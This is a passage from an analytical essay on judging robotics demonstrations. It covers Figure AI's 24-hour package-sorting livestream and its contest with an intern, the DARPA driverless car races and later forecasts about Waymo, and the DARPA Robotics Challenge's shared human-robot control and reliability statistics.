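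The work was much less impressive for its variety than for its length. humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* cites an investor, Jesse Coors-Blankenship, who said that the conveyor was a large loop that kept bringing back the same packages. If the loop held 500 packages, each one would have passed the robots about 500 times. The run was therefore a good test of endurance but not of generalization, since a real warehouse receives packages that its robots have never seen.

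### What "without a failure" counted

Adcock reported zero failures, but viewers saw mistakes. heise reported that the robots dropped one package on the floor and placed others badly. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot had knocked off the conveyor. She found the length of the run impressive but thought the machines looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a logistics centre.

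The two accounts are compatible because they count different things. Human Progress' *Humanoid Robots Process 250k Packages Without Failure* reports no "hardware failure". Helix handled software trouble with automatic resets. Adcock explained that it triggered one if a robot got stuck or met a situation too unlike its training, and that viewers would occasionally see this. A robot with a more serious fault could walk off for maintenance while another took over.

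The most exact definition of failure came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. It took bets on how long the robots would last, and Struct's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run between 8 and 50 hours without failure* reproduces the rules of one market. Those rules defined a failure as the start of any two-minute period in which the package counter did not rise. At three seconds per package, a robot could miss nearly 40 in a row without that counting as a failure.

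| Possible meaning of "failure" | What would not count |
|---|---|
| A robot's hardware breaks down | Dropped or misplaced packages, software resets |
| No package goes onto the belt for two minutes | Shorter stoppages, and a breakdown if another robot takes over in time |
| A person has to step in | Automatic resets, and mistakes that nobody corrects |
| A package ends up on the floor or with its barcode facing up | Resets that delay the line without spoiling a package |

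The robots plainly failed by the last definition. But if Adcock's report is right, the whole line never stopped in 200 hours, so the zero-failure bound applies to line stoppages. The 95% upper bound is 3/200, or 0.015 stoppages per hour, which is one stoppage in about 67 hours on average. With no stoppages, the planned eight-hour shift could only have given a bound of one in 2.7 hours. A line that stopped every 67 hours would still stop two or three times in a week of continuous work.

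This calculation still holds even though Figure extended the run while it was going well. A line with a given failure rate has the same chance of surviving its first 200 hours whether or not anyone planned to run it that long. Discarding attempts would invalidate the calculation, but Figure had announced the start publicly, so it could not begin again unnoticed.

However, the bound applies to a team with replacements. According to heise, three robots did all the sorting, so each worked for only about 67 hours if they shared the load evenly. That is too short a time to reveal a part that wears out after 500 hours.

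Accuracy matters most to a warehouse, and the total of 249,560 packages does not measure it. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run*, Adcock gave a goal of flipping 90% of packages so that a scanner could read the barcode. At exactly that rate, the robots would have put down about 25,000 packages wrongly, or 125 an hour, and Figure could still have reported zero failures.

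The goal is surprisingly low, given that Figure had already published better numbers. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, from June 2025, reported that an earlier robot oriented about 95% of shipping labels correctly, up from about 70% three months before. Its fastest version took 4.05 seconds per package with accuracy above 92%. The 2026 robots took nearly 30% less time per package, so they may have given up some accuracy for speed. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, from early 2025, reported a similar tradeoff, in which speeding up the robot's movements by more than 50% made them imprecise and forced frequent resets.

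### Accusations of teleoperation

Many viewers thought people were secretly controlling the robots. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* describes one robot that appeared to touch its head. Some viewers took this for an operator adjusting a headset, as others had in Miami. Adcock told Bloomberg that there was "absolutely no teleoperation". He said that a robot sometimes moved its left hand up out of the way when it turned left to grab packages, and that viewers would see this "every single time the robot turns for packages".

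Anyone can check his explanation by comparing the turns in the recording. A gesture that recurs whenever the robot makes the same turn looks like a learned habit, since a person would adjust a headset only now and then. TechRadar's reporter also rejected the accusation, partly by arguing that Figure "has no reason to lie". That argument is weak, because Business Insider valued the company at nearly $40 billion and it is trying to win customers.

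A human-looking gesture is weak evidence that a robot has an operator, because a robot trained on human demonstrations may move like a person even when nobody is controlling it. Figure's Helix learns from such demonstrations, and in its early 2025 report Figure describes working closely with teleoperators to make their movements more uniform.

The same report is also evidence against a hidden operator. With its movements sped up, Helix handled packages faster than the people whose demonstrations it had learned from. If that was still true in 2026, an operator would have struggled to keep up a pace of 2.89 seconds per package. Figure published the result more than a year before the accusations, so it was not a response to them. But the length of the stream proves little about control, since operators can work in shifts as the robots did. The robots were probably autonomous, but viewers don't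 have the communication-link records that would prove it.

### The ten-hour contest with an intern

On 17 May, while the livestream was still running, Figure held a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest between its robots and one of its interns, Aime. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robots 12,732, averaging 2.79 and 2.83 seconds per package.

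Both averages are ten hours divided by the number of packages, so they include Aime's breaks. Aime was legally entitled to rest and lunch, while the robots replaced one another and kept the line moving. ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) reports that the robots took the lead around the fifth hour, while Aime was on a bathroom break, and then lost it again. The final gap of 192 packages is only about nine minutes of work. If Aime's breaks totaled an hour, Aime sorted a package every 2.5 seconds while at the belt, which is clearly faster than the robots.

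For an employer, the total over a shift matters more than the pace between breaks, and the robots' total nearly matched Aime's. The robots also finished in better condition. Adcock joked that Aime's left forearm was "basically broken", while the robots carried on sorting. But Aime competed alone against a relay of machines, and an employer would have to buy all of them to fill one place at the belt. If the scores came from the same kind of counter the gamblers relied on, they didn't account for mistakes by either side.

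Adcock declared that this was "the last time a human will ever win". That is plausible for this task, because Figure's time per package had fallen from 4.05 seconds to 2.83 in less than a year. But the contest is weak evidence for his claim, since Figure chose the task, the opponent and the length of the shift. An experienced warehouse worker might have beaten the robots by much more than an intern did.

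### What an outside referee would have added

A referee would have written down what counted as a failure before the first package moved. Gamblers ended up defining failure themselves, but they had to rely on Figure's own video and counter to settle their bets. A referee could also have logged resets, people who approached the robots, and which robot was working at each moment. Checking the network connection, or cutting it for an hour, would have addressed the accusations of teleoperation.

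Measuring accuracy would have taken little effort. A referee could have checked the barcodes on 400 packages picked at random from across the eight days, a number the robots handled in less than twenty minutes. If 90% were facing the right way, the rate for all eight days would very likely be between about 87% and 93%. Testing the robots on a few hundred new packages from a real depot would have shown how much they depended on the familiar ones in the loop.

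Even with a referee, Figure would have been demonstrating a task it had chosen and practised for more than a year. The referee would also have to set the task to test how the robots handle work Figure didn't choose, and open it to competitors to compare them with other companies' machines.

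## DARPA's driverless car races and what came after

About twenty years before Figure's livestream, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran three contests with most of the safeguards that the livestream lacked. Driverless vehicles raced across the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005, and through the streets of a closed air base in California in 2007. DARPA chose the courses, kept the details from the teams until shortly before the start, and recorded how far the robots got. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so we can compare what people concluded from the races with what happened over the next two decades.

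### How the rules kept people out of the driving

DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that vehicles in the 2005 race had to drive fully autonomously, with no people or animals on board. DARPA gave every team the same wireless switch to build into its vehicle. Its staff could use the switch to start or stop the robot but not to steer it. A control vehicle with such a switch followed each robot. In *Stanley*, the Stanford team's account of its car, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) write that teams saw their robots at the starting line and then, if they were lucky, at the finish.

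A hidden operator would have had a hard time controlling a vehicle under these conditions. DARPA needed four hilltop radio sites spread over 500 square miles just to track and communicate with the vehicles, and a hidden operator would have needed a video link over the same terrain.

The rules also made it hard for teams to prepare the drive in advance, the way Tesla did for its 2016 film. DARPA closed the area to teams ten weeks before the 2005 race and revealed the route two hours before the start. The route came as a computer file of 2,935 points, each with a position, a speed limit and the width of the corridor the robot had to stay inside. The file helped substantially because the robots never had to decide which way to go. Thrun and colleagues describe the race as mainly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

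Some teams added preparation of their own. In the 2004 race, according to Scientific American, a vehicle called Sandstorm carried far more detailed route instructions than any of its 14 rivals. It went the furthest, but still covered only a short distance.

In 2007 the teams received a map of the streets two days ahead, and each robot's list of checkpoints five minutes before its start. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), a paper on Stanford's second car, reports that teams also had an aerial photograph, which they could use to improve the map by hand. The final consisted of several missions. The robots drove each one without their teams' help, but *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher) notes that teams could recover and reposition their vehicles between missions.

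### From seven miles to 132

| Race | Applications | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, desert, 142 miles | 106 | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
| 2005, desert, 132 miles | 195 | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| 2007, streets, about 55 miles | 89 | 11 | 6 | Just over 4 hours |

The first race, on 13 March 2004, ran from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, with a prize of a million dollars for the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours. Nobody won it. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that only eight vehicles made it past the starting gate. Sandstorm, built by Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went farthest, covering 7.4 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another robot went into reverse when it came to some sagebrush.

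DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race 19 months later, on 8 October 2005. Five vehicles finished. Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles per hour, about 11 minutes ahead of the second-place vehicle. The fifth finisher, a huge truck called TerraMax, missed the ten-hour limit. DARPA stopped it at sunset to protect the crew following it, left it running in the desert overnight, and let it finish the next day. People also added five gallons of diesel, a minor intervention.

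Five of the 23 robots finished, or 22%. The median robot covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the course, so headlines about Stanley gave a poor picture of the field. Fewer than 3% of the 195 applicants finished, although many of them never had a working vehicle.

DARPA's other data suggest that the finishers succeeded more through reliability than luck. At the qualifying event, 43 teams had at least three tries each at a 2.5-mile course with a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked GPS signals. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, but only five finished all three. Stanley was the only robot to clear every gate in every run without hitting anything. Both of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles finished the race, which would have happened about 4% of the time if the five finishers had been picked at random.

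DARPA's selection process also provides rare data on how well videos predict performance. Every applicant had to submit a five-minute video of its vehicle, and at least two DARPA engineers scored each one on set criteria, such as whether it showed the sensors working. DARPA later found a "significant correlation" between these scores and how the vehicles did in the race. It published no figure and was judging its own method, but the result suggests that videos are much more informative when an outsider specifies what they must show and compares many makers' videos on the same points.

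### How Stanley saw the road

Stanford's car, Stanley, was a Volkswagen Touareg with computers in the boot and sensors on the roof. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the course, so the Stanford team treated the race as a software problem.

Five laser scanners on the car's roof pointed forward and down at different angles. Each measured the distance to a line of points across the ground ahead, and as the car moved, the lines built up a three-dimensional picture of the surface. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, such as 15 centimetres. It marked squares with laser readings but no such height difference as drivable, and squares without readings as unknown.

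The car shook as it drove, which made this test unreliable. If the software misjudges the car's tilt by half a degree, a point 30 metres ahead appears about 26 centimetres too high or too low, so flat ground can look like a rock. On test data, the simple version marked 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between two laser readings, so it changed the test to require stronger evidence when the readings were further apart. To tune the test, a person drove the car over clear ground, and the software learned from the ground under the wheels, which must have been drivable. With these changes, false alarms fell to 0.002%.

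Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles up to about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles per hour. The team thought it would have to reach 35, so they added a colour camera that could often see 70 metres ahead. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found drivable and looked for the same colours further away. It relearned continuously, and when Stanley drove from pavement onto grass it adapted in less than a second.

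Colour doesn't reliably show what is solid, so Stanley never used its camera to steer. If the camera could not find a clear path for 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers. Camera errors therefore slowed the car a little but didn't make it swerve.

Stanley drove at the lowest of several speeds that its software calculated. One was based on DARPA's limits and the sharpness of the next turn, and another on the steepness and roughness of the ground. When the car hit a rut, the software measured the jolt, cut the speed at once, and then raised it gradually. It learned how sharply to react from recordings of a person driving on rough ground. Limits worked out before the start set Stanley's speed for 68.2% of the course. Hills and rough ground slowed it for 18.1%, the camera for 13.1%, and lost satellite signals for 0.6%.

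Stanley had the route from DARPA's file but still needed to perceive the road. On Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, it drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the line in the file. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places.

### How close the winner came to losing

Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm. Stanley also had some luck. Its laser data stalled 17 times, nearly all between miles 22 and 35, which filled its map with obstacles that weren't there. It swerved noticeably four times, including once onto a bank beside the road and once on an open lake bed. Those two swerves did no harm, but a similar one on Beer Bottle Pass could have ended its race.

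Stanford's test records are better evidence of Stanley's reliability than its win. The average distance between failures that forced a human driver to take over rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the car had no such failures in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event. By the rule for failure-free runs, 418 miles support a claim of at most one failure per 139 miles. A car that failed that often would complete a 132-mile course about 39% of the time. Stanley was probably more reliable than that, but its testing was not enough to show that it was likely to finish.

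### City streets in 2007

For the Urban Challenge, held on 3 November 2007, DARPA added traffic. Robots had to merge, overtake, park, take turns at four-way stops, and make a U-turn when a road was blocked. DARPA put 30 cars with professional drivers on the streets alongside the 11 finalists. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that 150 officials judged the driving using the *California Driver Handbook*, which neither DARPA nor the teams had written.

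Officials had removed almost half of the finalists by mid-morning. They stopped TerraMax just before it drove into a building, and another robot pulled into a carport. MIT's and Cornell's robots collided at low speed, but officials separated them and let them continue, and MIT's finished fourth. Six robots finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won the $2 million prize. It averaged 14 miles per hour and, according to Electronic Design, finished about 20 minutes faster than Stanford's Junior. In *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, the winning team's paper, Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) concede that Boss "made a few mistakes".

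The share of starters that finished rose from 22% to 55%, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 2007 course was less than half as long and DARPA had admitted fewer robots to the final. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) notes that DARPA also made navigation easier in 2007 by providing closely spaced waypoints along the route. Pippine, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, a briefing by organisers of DARPA's later contest for rescue robots, warn that it is tempting to adjust a contest's difficulty so that more teams finish. DARPA has a reason to want finishers, because it has to justify its prize money to Congress.

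### What the races left out

The 2007 course had no pedestrians or cyclists and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The races took place in the desert in daylight, so no robot had to cope with snow or drive through a city at night. Thrun, who led the Stanford team, wrote in *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) that the contests were "far simpler than everyday driving". He listed rare events that the contests had not tested, such as moved lanes and construction zones, and called the robots "far too unreliable for practical use".

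The races' biggest shortcoming as evidence was that they were too short to show how often the cars would crash. Thrun's article reports nearly 6 million accidents and 42,000 deaths a year on American roads. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, which works out to roughly one accident every 500,000 miles and one death every 70 million. The finishers of the 2005 and 2007 finals drove about 1,000 miles in total. A car that crashed once every 5,000 miles, a hundred times as often as a person, would still finish a 55-mile course 99% of the time.

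The early progress was also easy to extrapolate too far. Stanley's average distance between failures grew twentyfold in seven months, a pace that would have taken it to 500,000 miles by the summer of 2007, before the Urban Challenge. A takeover in testing is not the same as an accident, but the main flaw in the calculation is that failures get harder to find as they become rarer. A single test car driving day and night at 20 miles per hour would need about seven months to meet a problem that occurs once in 100,000 miles. Engineers then have to fix it and drive much further to confirm the fix works.

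In *Autonomous Driving*, Berger and Rumpe (2014) reviewed the finalists' research from the five years after the Urban Challenge. They concluded that software engineering in particular needed more work before mass-market cars could drive safely through cities.

### Forecasts that failed

Before the races, Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA used its prizes to speed up progress towards it. After the 2005 race, DARPA told Congress that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds and distances. That was true, but the military fell far short of the 2015 goal.

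The best-known civilian forecasts came from experts. Chris Urmson led the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007 and later ran Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. In a 2015 talk, quoted by Understanding AI, he said his 11-year-old son would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was more a goal than a prediction, and the team did not meet it.

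In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. The company had first-hand experience, because its engineers had entered a vehicle in the 2007 contest, as *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) describes. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD". As of late 2026, nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

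All three had reasons to sound optimistic in public because they were competing for engineers and investors. But their errors also fit what they could have learned from the races. Urmson and Ford's engineers had seen robots go from driving seven miles to completing a whole city course in under four years, which didn't show them how long it would take to eliminate the rare failures.

Thrun was more cautious about reliability, but he also got the order of events wrong. He expected self-driving to begin on highways, which he called "by far the easiest environments for robotic driving", with door-to-door taxis coming later. Waymo established its taxi service on city streets first. Highways have fewer kinds of obstacle, but a car whose software can't handle a situation can usually slow down and stop in a city, and stopping is far more dangerous among traffic moving at 65 miles per hour.

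### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo operates driverless taxis in 11 cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of June, Waymo's cars had traveled more than 270 million miles without a driver, about 270,000 times the combined distance covered by all the finishers in DARPA's 2005 and 2007 finals.

By Waymo's own analysis of those miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. Injury crashes are common enough that chance cannot explain so large a gap, though Waymo also chooses where its cars drive. Fatal accidents are too rare for a precise comparison, because at the rate in Thrun's article, human drivers would have had only about four in 270 million miles.

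Waymo's driving record is much closer to a complete capability claim than any race result. It is limited to particular cities but covers every mile driven there, including on bad days. It is less clear how much human help the cars get. Nobody sits at the wheel, but Waymo's remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck.

Rare events still cause trouble even for Waymo, which has the most experienced driverless fleet. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo still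 had no fix for one of the two problems at the end of the month. Thrun had listed construction zones 16 years earlier among the things the races had not tested.

### What the races got right

Every vehicle failed in the 2004 race, and many people concluded that the technology wasn't ready. Nineteen months later five vehicles finished, and Thrun told Orenstein (2005), in *Computerized Car Is Champ*, that "the impossible has been achieved". Thrun's view has held up. The 2005 race showed that computers could drive a car a long way over unfamiliar ground, and the 2007 race showed that they could drive among other cars. Waymo's record confirms that the problem was solvable.

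Losing entries also provided useful evidence, which a forecaster who studied only the winner would have missed. Team DAD's vehicle stopped after 26 miles in 2005, but it carried a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that scanned in every direction. Two years later, both Boss and Junior used a sensor of this type made by Velodyne, the company behind Team DAD.

The races did not show when a taxi service would be ready, and the first two did not show how the cars would behave around people. Waymo reached half a million rides a week 19 years after the Urban Challenge, well beyond the ten years that Rodney Brooks usually gives as the minimum for such a gap.

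### One success among many attempts

Driverless cars may be a misleading example, because people remember the DARPA races partly for what came afterwards, and contests that led nowhere are written about less. DARPA's Robotics Challenge ended in 2015 and paid its winner $2 million, but no rescue service comparable to Waymo has grown out of it. To estimate how often a contest success leads to a working product, a forecaster would need a list of all such contests, compiled without knowing their outcomes.

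Waymo is also an example chosen for its success. Dozens of driverless car start-ups entered the field in the mid-2010s, and most never ran a large driverless service. Judging the field by Waymo overstates how well it did, just as judging the 2005 race by Stanley, the winner, would. It is hard to say how much the races contributed to Waymo's success. DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits them with creating the research community that made fleets of autonomous vehicles a near certainty. They brought together Thrun, Urmson and many of the engineers whom Google later hired. But Google then paid for years of development that no prize could have funded, and its cars might have succeeded without the races, though later.

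The objection applies less to the timing. If driverless cars are one of the most successful cases, a typical robot that does well in a contest should take at least as long to reach wide use, or never get there. Robots for some tasks may still get there faster. A robot that drops a parcel is unlikely to kill anyone, so its makers can put it to work while it still makes mistakes that would be unacceptable on a road, and learn from them at the customer's site.

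## Rescue-robot contests and the remote operator

Nobody could steer a vehicle in DARPA's car races after it left the start, but the agency's next major robot contest, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, let people help control the robots. Control Design's *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* traces the contest to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, which showed the need for robots that could work where radiation or unstable buildings kept people out. Teams sent their robots through a mock disaster site and controlled them from out of sight, over a radio link that DARPA deliberately degraded.

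Allowing operators made the contest more realistic, because no fire brigade would send a robot into a damaged reactor without somebody watching. It also made the results harder to interpret. When a robot turns a valve, the success may be due to its software or to its operator.

### The trials and the finals

DARPA held the trials at a racetrack near Miami in December 2013. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, one at a time, with 30 minutes for each. The robots could draw power through a cable, and a safety rope caught them if they fell. The Japanese company Schaft won with 27 of a possible 32 points, while KAIST, a South Korean university, scored only 8.

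The finals, on 5 and 6 June 2015 in Pomona, California, were much harder. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes 23 teams competing for $3.5 million, with an hour for all eight tasks, onboard power and severely degraded communications. DARPA also took away the safety ropes. Each robot had to drive a small vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs, for one point each. If a robot got stuck, people could reset it, with a ten-minute penalty. Each team made one run a day, and DARPA ranked the teams by their better run, with the faster time breaking ties.

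| Team | Robot | Tasks completed, better run | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-Hubo | 8 | 44 min 28 s |
| IHMC | Running Man | 8 | 50 min 26 s |
| Tartan Rescue | CHIMP | 8 | 55 min 15 s |
| NimbRo | Momaro | 7 | 34 min 0 s |
| RoboSimian | RoboSimian | 7 | 47 min 59 s |
| MIT | Helios | 7 | 50 min 25 s |
| WPI-CMU | Warner | 7 | 56 min 6 s |

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, and the median team completed four. KAIST scored only 8 points in the trials, but 18 months later it won the finals and $2 million, an improvement almost as sudden as the one between DARPA's first two desert races. Schaft, which had won the trials, did not compete in the finals because Google had bought the company and withdrew it.

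Counting only the better run also made the robots look more reliable than they were. A robot that completes the course half the time has a 75% chance of doing so at least once in two runs. Each of the top three robots completed all eight tasks in only one of its two runs, CHIMP on the first day and the robots from KAIST and IHMC, a research institute in Florida, on the second.

Some designs suited the course better than they would suit a real disaster. The Verge's *Transforming robot crowned the winner of DARPA's Robotics Challenge* describes how DRC-Hubo could roll on wheels in its knees, a great advantage on a flat floor. Robots could also push through light debris instead of walking over tilted cinder blocks, and the wheeled robots did. The robots from teams NimbRo and RoboSimian never attempted the stairs but still finished fourth and fifth.

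### What the operators did

After the finals, members of the joint Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon team (WPI-CMU) asked the other teams what had happened to their robots. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues combine those reports with their own review of the videos. They conclude that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. Nearly every team had settled on a similar form of shared control, in which a person chose targets and the robot carried out the movements.

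To turn a valve, for example, an operator looked at a camera image or a laser scan and marked where the valve was. On many teams, software then refined the position, worked out the valve's size and ran a turning motion that engineers had prepared. If everything went well, the operator typically only had to mark the valve. The robots planned their own footsteps, which an operator could adjust, and kept their balance automatically.

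The robots needed so little help partly because the teams knew what to expect. DARPA had told them what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle they would face, so most teams stored a single plan for each task and prepared for little variation. No robot in the finals could follow an order such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise" by finding the valve on a map and adapting a suitable method from a library. Atkeson and colleagues say that this ability was the most anyone could have hoped for.

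The WPI-CMU team described its own arrangements in more detail in *No Falls, No Resets*, another paper by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues. Its robot, Warner, was one of several Atlas humanoids in the contest, all built by Boston Dynamics.

| Task | What the operators did | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Steered, and chose a speed | Turned the wheel, estimated its speed from camera images and worked the accelerator with its ankle |
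| Getting out of the vehicle | Gave some input along the way | Moved through poses that engineers had worked out beforehand, adjusting them to its sensor readings |
| Crossing rubble | Watched for bad steps and worked out how to recover | Placed its feet and kept its balance |
| Surprise task | Controlled the robot directly and ordered simple grasps | Kept its balance and closed its hand on command |

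The team automated only the part of driving that the operators found hard. The operators could steer well even when the picture reached them late, but they struggled to control the speed by telling the robot when to press the pedal.

The surprise task is the most informative for a forecaster because it was the only task the engineers could not prepare for. The operators went back to controlling the robot directly, so its success at something new was evidence of the operators' ability to generalize.

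### The radio link as a test of autonomy

DARPA limited how much the operators could help by restricting what they could see and send. While the robots worked indoors, the fast link that carried camera images and laser scans cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time. Only a slow link of 9,600 bits per second stayed on throughout.

At that speed, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 14 minutes to send. Six numbers can describe a valve's position and orientation, and they take about a fiftieth of a second. An operator could therefore tell the robot where the valve was, but could not watch the hand and correct it moment by moment. A robot that turned the valve during a blackout must have controlled its arm itself.

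A slow link is a stronger safeguard than a company's promise that nobody is teleoperating its robot, because the operator physically cannot do the work over it. If an organiser repeated a task with faster and slower links, the drop in performance would show how much the robot depended on its operator. However, the operator can still decide what the robot does next, because choosing a target takes very few bits. Atkeson and colleagues think many teams relied too heavily on the operator and the slow link to make up for weak perception software.

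Two accidental communication failures tested the robots more severely than DARPA had intended. On the second day, Warner stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes because it had lost contact with its operators in an area that should have had full communications. CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the vehicle. Atkeson and colleagues point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course autonomously. Its team could have prepared for an outage but had not expected one at that point.

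### Why runs went wrong

The top six teams all made major operator errors, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues concluded from the contest that the operators were the problem, rather than the robots as they had expected. Even after months of practice, the operators made mistakes when they hurried.

One reason for collecting the reports was a dispute between Carnegie Mellon's two teams. Tartan Rescue's CHIMP, which moved on tracks, fell even though it was not supposed to, while Warner, which walked on two legs, stayed upright. Some people argued that CHIMP would have been just as steady if its operators had gone as slowly as Warner's. The reports partly support this, because haste caused operator errors, but Atkeson and colleagues found no case in which a robot fell because it was moving too fast. The competitors volunteered these explanations,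 so the causes are less certain than the fact that the robots fell.

Small differences between the practice site and the real one also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with the drill because the bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot fell as it came off the rubble because its estimate of the ground's height was wrong by four centimetres. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable in its replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on its battery for the first time. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that extensive testing in simulation and in replicas had not revealed.

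The replicas were meant to be identical to DARPA's course, so these failures are stronger evidence about generalization than the 20% gap between two laboratories that Norton and Flynn cite. A success rate measured in a team's own replica overestimated how well the robot would perform on nearly the same task a few weeks later.

Atkeson and colleagues conclude that although roboticists had published many videos of convincing performances, most robots did poorly and often fell when the roboticists "did not control the test". The videos need not have been dishonest, since a team filming in its own laboratory can choose the drill bit and try again if the drill slips.

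Some of the gap is arithmetic. A robot that succeeds at each of eight tasks 90% of the time could appear in eight honest and impressive videos, yet it would complete all eight in a row only 43% of the time. Hardware failures made this worse. The WPI-CMU team's Atlas went only hours, or at most days, between breakdowns, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team and IHMC skipped most of the tasks at DARPA's rehearsal because DARPA did not allow safety ropes and they feared that a fall would wreck their robots.

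### The humanoid that stayed up

WPI-CMU was the only team that attempted every task on both days without a fall or a reset. It scored 14 of 16 points. The team planned to go slowly enough to avoid falling and still finish within the hour, and its first run ended only about 30 seconds before the limit. Its robot, Warner, took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, although it could walk four times as fast.

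It also had software to predict falls. A robot's capture point is roughly the spot on the ground where it would have to put its foot to come to a stop. If the robot's centre of mass is at height z, horizontal position x and moving with velocity v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the capture point is

x + v√(z/g).

When that point lies outside the area under and between the feet, the robot will fall unless it takes a step. But the formula leaves out forces from the surroundings. A robot that is pushing too hard against a wall may be standing still, so v is zero and the capture point gives no warning. WPI-CMU therefore estimated the horizontal force F on the robot and added a correction. For a robot of mass m, the corrected point is

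x + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg).

A steady push of 100 newtons, about the weight of ten litres of water, moves the point by about 7 centimetres on a 150-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is one metre up. That is a large part of the distance from the middle of a foot to its edge. When the corrected point left a safe zone while the robot was using its arms, the software froze the robot and let the operators take over.

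On the second day, Warner's right forearm failed as it started to cut the wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the movement, and an operator returned the robot to a stable position. According to the team, the warning system prevented two falls in the finals. Operators also stopped the robot when it put a foot down across two cinder blocks, then worked out how to get it off.

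Warner earned 14 of 16 points. It failed both times at the drill, once because of a flaw in the program and once because of the broken forearm, so it never cut the wall. It succeeded in all 14 attempts at the other tasks. The tasks were not equally hard; if they had been, the score would support a success rate of at least about 66% per task, at 95% confidence.

The team had also fitted the vehicle with wooden blocks to hold the robot in its seat, an extension to the accelerator pedal because the robot didn't fit behind the wheel, a bar for it to hold and a step for climbing down. With these aids, Warner got out safely all four times at the event, including the rehearsal and a battery test. That is good evidence that Warner could get out of this modified vehicle, but an emergency crew would not have time to fit blocks and a step to whatever vehicle was parked outside the plant.

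WPI-CMU finished only seventh because DARPA ranked teams by their best hour and gave no credit for consistency. Atkeson and colleagues argue that robots are useless in a disaster if humans have to rescue them. They say that, of the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU and CHIMP would have been useful by that standard. Both teams came from Carnegie Mellon, the lead author's university, but others can check this claim by counting resets. Atkeson and colleagues add that no robot in the contest, including theirs, could have coped with Fukushima.

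### The reels of falling robots

Most people who saw any of the finals saw the robots fall. DARPA published a compilation of falls that drew 140,000 views in a month, and IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published another that drew 1.4 million. Atkeson and colleagues wish both videos had included some of the successes and explained why the robots fell.

The 23 teams had up to 46 hours of running time in total. The reels left out nearly all of it, including KAIST's 44-minute run and the 14 tasks that Warner completed without falling.

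Clips of falls also leave out the operator. The teams reported that some falls began with an operator's mistake, but viewers naturally blame the robot's balance. The clips therefore made the robots look clumsier and more autonomous than they were.

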